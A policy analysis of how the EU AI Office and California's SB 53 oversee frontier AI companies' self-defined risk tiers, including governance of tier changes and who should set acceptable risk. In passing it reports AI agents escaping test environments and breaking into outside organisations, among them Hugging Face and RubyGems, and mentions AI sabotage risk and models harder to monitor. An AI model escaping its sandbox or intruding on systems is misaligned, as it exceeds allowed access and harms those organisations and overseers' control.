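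The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Other reports give later dates because they refer to later announcements. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies (AFP in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

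The Commission asked only some of these companies about safety. Euractiv reported that it had asked more than 30 companies about copyright and had asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Mätzler also writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. She described no questions about where a company sets its tiers or why, although the additional Article 55 questions may have covered this.

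The Commission didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen said it hadn't written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them.

On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed in July that their models had escaped test environments and broken into outside organisations. OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

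According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was asking by late November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor. The question about risk assessment is the most relevant to the tiers. Under the Code, companies should update their frameworks after incidents, as the Future of Life Institute explains, so a company that left its loss-of-control tier unchanged after an escape would need a good reason.

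Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

These cases may show whether the AI Office can challenge a company's risk assessment when the harm occurs before release. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin reports that lawyers argue this puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Office could contest the tiers of a model on the market but would have much less say over one not yet released, regardless of the Code's provisions on development.

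The incidents also showed how much depends on undefined words in the Act itself. Companies must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an attack by its agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The company is the first to judge what counts as "serious", just as it first judges what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" in its own tiers.

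### Whether the Office has enough staff

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If there are 5 to 15 providers of models with systemic risk, as the Code's chairs assumed, the unit has about two to seven people per provider. That is probably enough to read every framework and question its tiers, but it is a small number for running independent tests across four areas of risk while also investigating incidents.

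According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and other groups also wrote to EU leaders, saying that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including evaluation results.

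The Office does have outside help. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. Two panel members, Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, helped draft the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so the Office can ask them what they meant by "appropriate". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, according to Cornelißen. ENISA's findings could give the Office evidence about cyber tiers that doesn't come from the companies.

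### What California's Attorney General can sue over

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four grounds for penalizing a large frontier developer: failing to publish or transmit a "compliant document", failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, and failing to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that releases one model without three promised safeguards might have committed one violation or three.

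The maximum penalty is low for companies of this size. A developer counts as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so the penalty for a single violation is at most 0.2% of its revenue. In the EU, the maximum is never less than 3% of turnover.

SB 53 deals with breach more directly than the EU rules do. A company violates the law simply by breaking its promise, so the Attorney General doesn't have to show that the release was dangerous, although the danger would affect the size of the penalty.

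Misdescription is also a clear ground for objection. A company must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with its framework. The good-faith defence applies only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still be unlawful. Because the defence covers only statements, it does not protect a company that breaks its own framework by sincerely misreading it and leaving out a safeguard.

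The Attorney General has fewer ways to investigate than the AI Office. SB 53 gives the state no power to test a model or demand access to it, so an investigation would have to begin with published documents, incident reports or information from employees. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. It also protects them if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Such an employee could therefore report a tier they thought was recklessly high, but the Attorney General might have no ground to sue.

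### Does a weak but honest tier break SB 53?

Suppose a company publishes a single biological threshold, which a model reaches when it can design and produce a new pathogen without human help. The company describes this threshold accurately, tests for it and follows its framework. Its latest model falls below the threshold but can guide a novice through making a known pathogen that could kill hundreds of people.

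The Attorney General could argue that the company has not published a "compliant document". The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify models whose capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", and the statute defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with a biological weapon. This threshold doesn't identify such models. The statute also defines a framework as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document that omits the most obvious route to a biological attack arguably does none of these for that risk. The Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. It also wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

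The company could reply that the law requires it only to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, and that these are the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", whether or not they are good ones. The Legislature set standards of quality elsewhere in the law. Redactions must be "necessary", the schedule for reporting on internal use must be "reasonable" and a defence for a false statement requires reasonableness, but no such word qualifies the thresholds. The phrase about due care appears in the findings, not among the duties. Lawmakers had also removed an earlier requirement to describe thresholds "in specific detail". A court might hesitate to penalise a company for failing to meet a standard that the law does not state.

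The company's argument is stronger when its tiers are merely lenient, because nothing in SB 53 would let a court decide that a cyber threshold should be 50 tasks instead of 75. The Attorney General's argument is stronger when a threshold cannot serve its statutory purpose, as in the biological example, because a court could see the mismatch by comparing the framework with the definition of catastrophic risk. Even then, the outcome would be uncertain. If the Attorney General won, the company would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 doesn't authorise the Attorney General to write a better threshold or block the release.

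Separately, if the company claimed that models below its tier's threshold posed no catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could challenge that claim as false. The company would then have to show that the claim was both reasonable and sincere. A cautious company would publish the threshold without making the claim.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the power to interpret

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to press accounts at the time, the two disagreed about when the framework required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant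 to require them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

The two sides therefore disagreed about what the tier required, not whether the model had reached it. The Midas Project couldn't sue to enforce its interpretation, because only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. The statute doesn't require the Attorney General to answer a complaint or explain a decision not to sue. So a dispute like this can end before anyone with legal authority decides what the tier required, and the company's interpretation then prevails in practice.

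If such a case reached a court, SB 53 has no rule on whose interpretation the judge should prefer. The judge could go by what the company intended, since the company knows that best. But the company could then settle any ambiguity in its own favour afterwards, and the duty to comply with the framework would mean little. The judge could instead read ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts sometimes do with contracts. That would encourage clear drafting, but it could also penalise a company for trying to describe a complicated safeguard in detail.

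A better test would be how an informed outsider would have read the framework on the day of the release. The law requires companies to publish their frameworks so that outsiders can rely on them, and outsiders can't rely on an intention the company never stated. Evidence of how the company had applied the same words to earlier models would still be relevant, especially if the company had published it. Under this test, the text would have to support OpenAI's reading, even if OpenAI sincerely held it.

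A company can also clarify its wording, but this again raises the question of what the original text meant. SB 53 requires the company to publish and justify any "material modification" to its framework within 30 days. It may not need to justify a clarification that only explains what the text already meant, but if the text originally required safeguards for more models, the clarification has weakened the tier.

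The EU has an easier way to avoid such disputes. Before a company releases a model, the AI Office can ask it what an ambiguous tier means and keep a record of the answer. The company could change its mind later, but it would have to explain why. This works only if the Office notices the ambiguity in time. The public also won't know how to read the framework if the agreement is private.

### Why vague tiers are safer for companies

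If a law punishes a company for breaking its promises but not for promising little, a careful lawyer will advise the company to write "appropriate safeguards" instead of naming a particular safeguard and test score.

A company would probably worry less about the penalty for breaching a precise tier than about a lawsuit, an investigation into its internal tests and a public finding that it broke a safety law. Vague wording reduces the risk of all of these. Suppose a company plans ten releases and thinks each carries a 5% chance of one proven breach of a precise tier. Even at the maximum penalty of $1 million per breach, the expected cost is $500,000 (10 × 0.05 × $1 million), which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

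California limits this incentive in several ways. Its ban on misleading statements applies if a description is so vague that it misleads, for example if a company calls its testing rigorous but has no fixed test. A company that replaces precise tiers with vague ones must publish a justification. Publishing frameworks also lets customers, journalists and competitors compare them. But these limits put little pressure on a company whose framework was vague from the start and which never claimed otherwise. New York's requirement for detail and Illinois's auditors apply more.

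In the EU, vague wording is itself a risk, because a signatory whose tiers aren't measurable has already broken its commitments. Vague tiers also give a company little protection, since the AI Office can ask what a definition means, test the model regardless of the answer and require safeguards that the company never promised. How much this changes companies' behaviour depends on whether they expect the Office to check their tiers. Its first publicly known investigations concern escaped agents, not the wording of tiers.

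The two regimes can reinforce each other when a company uses one document for both, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI makes a tier measurable to satisfy the Code, it also makes a more precise promise under SB 53, and California's Attorney General can sue if it breaks that promise. A company could avoid this by writing a detailed framework for the EU and a vaguer one for California. SB 53 doesn't forbid that, although anyone who obtained both documents could ask why the California version was less precise about the same danger.

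## Who inside a company can change a tier, and what limits the change?

A company that is about to break one of its tiers can rewrite the tier instead. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires an outsider to approve the change beforehand, so the first check is whoever has to approve it inside the company.

### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. It also describes an arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient:

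- **Oversight** means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, would do this.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It falls to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping those executives and checking on them, including by carrying out risk assessments. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, does this and must not also run research or product development.
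- **Assurance** means telling the board whether the process is adequate. A head of internal audit could do this, with outside help where appropriate.

A company may divide the work differently if that suits its structure. The suggested arrangement separates the people who want to release a model from the people who measure its risks. By the same logic, the head of research might propose a new tier, the risk officer would assess it, and the board committee would approve it.

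Measure 8.1 doesn't say who must approve a change to a tier. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe how the company updates it and how the company determines that an update is "confirmed". The glossary defines a confirmed update as one that has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. If those procedures let the chief executive approve changes alone, the chief executive's approval is enough to confirm a weaker tier.

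*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the European Commission's digital directorate on 28 October, examines how companies should interpret these rules and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It analyses the measure's wording, purpose and legal context, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The checklist isn't binding, but the AI Office belongs to the same directorate, so signatories have good reason to take it seriously.

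SB 53 requires less. A company must describe its internal governance practices and how it revisits its framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, but it doesn't have to separate any roles.

Companies could improve their governance considerably by copying one another. In the grading study by Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, far above any company in the earlier table. Long experience of corporate governance didn't seem to help much, since Microsoft and Amazon both scored well behind Anthropic. One explanation Stelling and colleagues suggest is that such companies haven't written that experience into their AI frameworks.

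### Who approves changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust cannot veto the wording, but it has some indirect influence because it helps choose the board. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences.

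The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and approves relevant decisions to develop or release models. One person can therefore propose new wording, interpret the current wording and approve a release under it. Staff can take a suspected breach to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review, which covers whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

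Employees are another check, because they may notice when a published claim doesn't match what they know. Anthropic used to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company says it made the change because some of the material is highly sensitive and its workforce is growing.

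In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report and should at least do so next time. METR reviewed part of the August report anyway.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not require its board to approve a change before it takes effect. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

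These rules apply to the companies' voluntary policies. SB 53 does not require a company to use the same procedure for its legally binding framework.

### What a company must do when it changes a tier

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least every 12 months, counted from when the model goes on the market | At least once a year |
| Earlier review | Required if the company has reasonable grounds to think the framework, or its adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined | Depends on the criteria the company sets |
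| Explanation of a change | A changelog that gives how and why, for any update | A justification, for a "material modification" |
| Who receives it | The AI Office, without redactions, within five business days of internal approval | The public, within 30 days, with redactions allowed |
| Standard for the new version | "At least state-of-the-art" | None |
| Outside approval | None | None |

The Code's examples of grounds for an earlier review include a serious incident or near miss, a material change in a model's capabilities, and safeguards that have become less effective. The incident may involve a similar model from another company, so one developer's incident can require its competitors to re-examine their tiers.

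In the review, the company assesses whether the framework suits its models and its plans for them over the next 12 months. It also lists any instances in which it did not follow the framework, gives the reasons, and plans a remedy if the problem could recur. A company that broke a tier's requirements and then rewrote the tier should therefore have a record of the breach. Measure 1.4 doesn't require the company to send this review to the AI Office, but Measure 10.1 requires it to keep a record of its key decisions and provide it if the Office asks.

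The public may learn less in the EU than in California. Signatories publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, while under SB 53 everyone can read the justification. But California's government may learn less than EU regulators, because the company doesn't have to give the state an unredacted copy of the new framework.

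SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so the company is the first to judge whether a change counts as one. The two changes Anthropic made to the text of its policy in April 2026 show how difficult that could be. Anthropic says on its website that they did not significantly alter the substance. In the policy's changelog, it also calls them mostly clarifications, but adds that the new definition of the AI research threshold involved "some substantive changes". If a company made a similar change to its SB 53 framework, it could plausibly argue either way about whether it owed the public a justification.

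Suppose company B from the earlier invented example, whose cyber tier begins at 75 tasks solved, trains a new model that solves 80, and its board raises the tier to 90. Under the Code, B must explain the change in its changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The Code also sets a two-week deadline for confirming a framework before a release, but doesn't make clear whether this deadline covers updates. If it does, the Office has about a week to read the new version. If it doesn't, B could release the model before the Office has seen the new tier.

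In California, B has 30 days to publish the new framework and its justification. The statute doesn't specify which version binds B in the meantime. The better reading is that the old one does, because outsiders can't check compliance with an unpublished framework. Even then, B can avoid having the old framework apply to the release by publishing the new one that morning.

SB 53 sets no standard for the justification either. "We reassessed the threat" might be enough, provided that it isn't materially false or misleading.

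### Does "state-of-the-art" prevent a company from weakening a tier?

The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. That definition compares a new framework with the rest of the field rather than with the company's previous version. A company with an unusually strict tier could therefore relax it and still be at the forefront, while a company level with its best competitors could not relax its tier much without falling behind them.

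Comparing a company with other developers works better for testing methods than for threshold scores. There is no consensus on the score at which a cyber tier should begin, so the AI Office would struggle to show that 75 was state-of-the-art and 90 is not. It would have a stronger case if a company stopped trying to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, or replaced a test with an executive's opinion, while other developers still used better methods.

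Two of the Code's recitals, which explain how to read it, also favour the Office. In one, signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. In the other, they accept that every measure should serve to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a change made only to get a model released would be hard to defend. But another recital supports more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety, and a company could present a weaker-looking tier as one of those.

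The standard therefore prevents some weakening, but a company may lower a tier if it can show that the new one is still among the best available.

### How companies have revised their policies

Most of the evidence on revisions comes from voluntary policies, because the legal frameworks are new. Anthropic, whose record is the most detailed, has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A yearly review is therefore a very low minimum for a company whose models change this quickly.

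| Date | Before | After | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Tests at least every three months of accumulated improvements, with a sixfold buffer below the threshold | Tests every six months, with informal estimates in place of the buffer | Anthropic had recently fallen short of both rules |
| April 2025, OpenAI | No provision for what rivals do | OpenAI may reduce safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them | Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology |
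| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Eight days later, Anthropic released its first model under that standard |
| February 2026, Anthropic | No training or release unless safeguards keep risks acceptable | Its own plans, plus stricter recommendations that it won't follow alone | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its AI research threshold was getting harder to rule out |
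| July 2026, Anthropic | Unclear whether the AI research threshold covers AI that only offsets a slowdown | It does not | Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold |

The sixfold buffer in the first row was a safety margin meant to ensure that a model tested as safe would stay below the threshold even as developers scaled it up. Anthropic replaced it because the science of testing could not yet support such a precise figure, and lengthened the interval between tests because frequent tests left too little time to improve the methods. Both reasons are credible, but Anthropic had also failed to meet the rules it relaxed. It disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. If the policy had been an SB 53 framework, the revision would not have excused the earlier breaches.

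In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it had a model at the current level. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in distinct groups, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A little over three months later, the Code required signatories to define a tier that their model had not yet reached. Anthropic signed the Code, so it took on a duty similar to the one it had dropped.

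### The security change of May 2025

Anthropic's May 2025 revision did not change the tier but reduced what it required. ASL-3, the company's third set of safeguards, includes protection against the theft of model weights. The revision narrowed the list of attackers that this protection had to stop.

Anthropic reasoned that its biological threshold concerned many people getting access to a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's refusals, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For its AI research threshold, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the AI system itself, which requires no theft.

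This argument supports making jailbreaks the priority, but it is less persuasive as a reason to leave insiders out, because an insider who stole and published the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic had to assume that such a theft was unlikely, and the changelog gives no estimate of the likelihood. The company also knew that the standard was about to apply, because the release was only eight days away. That doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the standard without the change, but the company could have removed the doubt by stating whether its security already met the old wording.

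### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic narrowed its central promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new version makes that kind of promise only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead.

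MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) summarises several reasons Anthropic gave: capability thresholds had turned out to be blurrier than expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a single company could hardly meet the highest safety levels by itself. Only the first is a reason to correct a definition; the other two are reasons to promise less. Anthropic was fairly open about that, writing in the policy that the old version committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

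In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure, with regular risk reports, published safety goals and outside review in some cases. The first outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from automated research was very low.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it was already doing much of the work that crossing the AI research threshold would have required. This makes evasion a weaker explanation for this part of the change, though the timing invites suspicion. Under the old policy, once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case about the risk of misaligned models. But it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed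 the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 two weeks before the rewrite.

### A definition that changed as the company approached it

Anthropic's AI research threshold shows how much can depend on wording. In February 2026, the company defined it as fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. By July, it required progress at twice the expected pace and also twice the fastest past pace without significant help from AI.

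Suppose that AI capabilities never improved by more than 10 points a year before AI began to help with research. This year, other causes would have cut the gain to 5 points, but AI tools keep it at 10. Progress is twice what it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. This does not meet the threshold under the July wording, which would require a gain of 20 points. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace might simply continue.

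The February wording also compared progress with a historical period, which supports Anthropic's claim that it was clarifying its intent. But the fastest sustained pace may be higher than the typical pace from 2018 to 2024, and a higher baseline makes the threshold harder to reach.

The revision took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of 15 July and concluded that they had not doubled the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had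 not crossed the threshold, but a small change in the baseline would be enough to push the figure past 2.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than observations of current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Still, the decision is good evidence that the July revision didn't keep Anthropic out of the tier for good, since Anthropic declared the threshold met under the revised wording and before current models had clearly passed it.

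### Changes that leave the text alone

A company can also move a tier in practice without editing its framework. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and began to require a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The change probably improved testing, but it also let the decisive measurement change without board approval.

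OpenAI's April 2025 clause on rivals does something similar for safeguards. OpenAI may use it only if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released such a system, judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the adjustment and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are serious conditions, but for most of them, OpenAI itself decides whether it has complied. If a company put such a clause in its SB 53 framework, it could lower its safeguards while complying with the framework. It would arguably not have modified the framework, so it would not need to give a justification under the 30-day rule. Google's rule that it may accept weaker security when other developers do the same would work the same way.

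Revisions can also make a policy stricter. Google added a tier for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code required signatories to cover that risk, and added its tracked CBRN level in April 2026. A rule that made every change slow or difficult would have delayed these improvements too.

### How to tell a correction from a weaker requirement

A company will nearly always describe a revision as an improvement, and it may be right. The most useful evidence of whether it is would come from applying the old and new definitions to the same recent models. If both definitions put every model in the same tier, the revision had no immediate effect. If the new definition moves a model to a lower tier, the company should be able to identify a flaw in the old definition, such as a test that models could pass without being able to do the dangerous task.

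It also matters when the company first noticed the problem. A memo criticising a test is much better evidence if it was written six months before a model failed the test than if it was written the week after. The reviews and records that the Code requires could supply such memos, while SB 53 requires only an explanation written for publication.

A third sign is whether the safeguards changed along with the definition. A company that corrects a threshold has no obvious need to weaken the measures that apply above it. By this standard, the July 2026 revision looks mostly like a correction. The May 2025 change lowered a requirement, since it reduced the protection and kept the same definition of danger. The February 2026 rewrite made both kinds of change. The October 2024 revision is hard to classify because the buffer it removed was a bad rule, since nobody could measure it, but also provided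 a safety margin.

Outsiders usually can't make these comparisons because they lack the test results. METR had extensive access to private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The AI Office is better placed because it receives each new framework unredacted and can demand the results behind it. California's Attorney General would have to start from the justification the company chose to publish.

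## Should companies decide how much risk is acceptable?

The checks on company-defined tiers have gaps. No outsider has to approve a change to the tiers, and in California the Attorney General probably can't object to a tier just because it is lenient. Letting companies define the tiers may still be better than the alternatives, since anyone else who wrote them would have problems of their own.

### Why companies might be the right authors

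Companies know more about their models than anyone else does. They can study a model for months before the public sees it, and they employ many of the people who can interpret the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), the expert report that preceded SB 53, uses case studies from consumer products and energy to support a "trust but verify" approach, which relies on companies' expertise but checks their claims.

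But companies don't hold all the relevant knowledge. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable. A company that sets a threshold for biological risk has to guess how many people are trying to build a biological weapon, and an intelligence agency may have a better estimate.

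Legal definitions also go out of date. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the draft California report, warned that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. The final report asked policymakers to ensure they could replace the metric as well as the number. The EU's compute threshold has not changed despite calls for an update, whereas Anthropic published five versions of its policy in under five months. The risk of obsolescence is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute. It is a weaker argument against rules that an agency can revise every few months, and weaker still against a legal limit on harm, which doesn't become obsolete when a new model passes an old test.

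Leaving the choice to companies may also produce useful evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues worry about premature rules, but also that waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. They expect SB 53 to ease this "evidence dilemma" because later laws can draw on what companies disclose. They call the law a critical first step and say it should not be the last.

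Regulators could in principle learn which tiers work best when companies use different ones, but only if somebody can compare the results. Companies currently use different tests, baselines and words of degree. The harms are also rare, so several years without an accident may not show whether a company's tier is careful or reckless. The California report seems to have anticipated part of this problem, because it recommended "clear standards developed by policymakers" to guide what companies publish. SB 53 requires companies to publish but leaves out most of those standards.

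Some of the people behind these two reports now work for the companies they wrote about. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write the Carnegie one, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, is at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the Carnegie report before they moved. Another contributor has joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports. These moves suggest that governments and companies are drawing on the same small pool of experts, but they don't refute the reports' arguments.

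The remaining argument is about timing, and it supports setting a limit early, whoever sets it. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder. A limit written by a regulator would restrain the company at least as well, and the company couldn't rewrite it shortly before a release.

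### Who bears the risk and who sets the limit

An AI-assisted pandemic could kill people who are not customers, employees or shareholders of the company that built the model. Many of them would live in countries with no frontier AI companies and no AI law. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as a reason why companies alone shouldn't set risk tolerances. It adds that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poor one, and cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

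Companies can't easily claim to speak for the public either. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The survey measured general attitudes, not how much risk people would accept, and companies have mostly not asked the public about the latter. In the grading study by Stelling and colleagues, almost no company earned any credit for seeking outside or public views on its limits.

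Companies also profit from lenient limits. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion and be worth another $1 billion to users, but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm of $5 billion exceeds the $3 billion benefit, so the release would be bad for society. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its expected loss is only $500 million, which leaves an expected profit of $1.5 billion. Executives may care about more than money, and a few have delayed releases at a cost to their companies, but this is a poor incentive for whoever sets the limit.

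Competition makes the incentive stronger. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have rules that let them take rivals' behaviour into account in some circumstances. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could lead each company to behave recklessly "in part because it reasons that its competitors will behave recklessly". Regulators usually care about marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to an existing baseline, but it is unclear whether that baseline should include other companies' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers still use inconsistent baselines.

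A moving baseline can hide a large increase in danger. If five companies take turns releasing a model 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, each may reasonably call its own 10% acceptable. By the fifth release, the danger has grown by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), though no one has decided that a total increase of that size is acceptable.

Even with a fixed baseline, limits for individual companies don't control the total risk. If five companies each accept an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9% a year (1 − 0.99⁵). No one can do this calculation for real companies, because they publish capability thresholds without probabilities.

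Koessler and colleagues explain that US aerospace regulators once limited the risks of explosive debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches to 30 in a million each, and later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined. They could do this because all three limits used the same unit. If one company defines its tier as "meaningful" help for a novice and another as a score on a private test, a regulator can't add them together.

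### Measuring danger and deciding how much to accept

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the task of finding out how dangerous a model is with the task of deciding how much danger the public must bear. Companies have a strong claim to the first task because they have the expertise. But knowing how a virus spreads, or how well a model can explain it, doesn't qualify anyone to decide what risk of a pandemic is acceptable.

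Koessler and colleagues make this division precise. They use *risk threshold*, as distinct from a capability threshold, to mean the combination of likelihood and severity at which a harm becomes unacceptable. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, treats the risk from a plant as unacceptable if its yearly chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and as broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million. The regulator can set these limits without telling engineers how thick a pipe should be.

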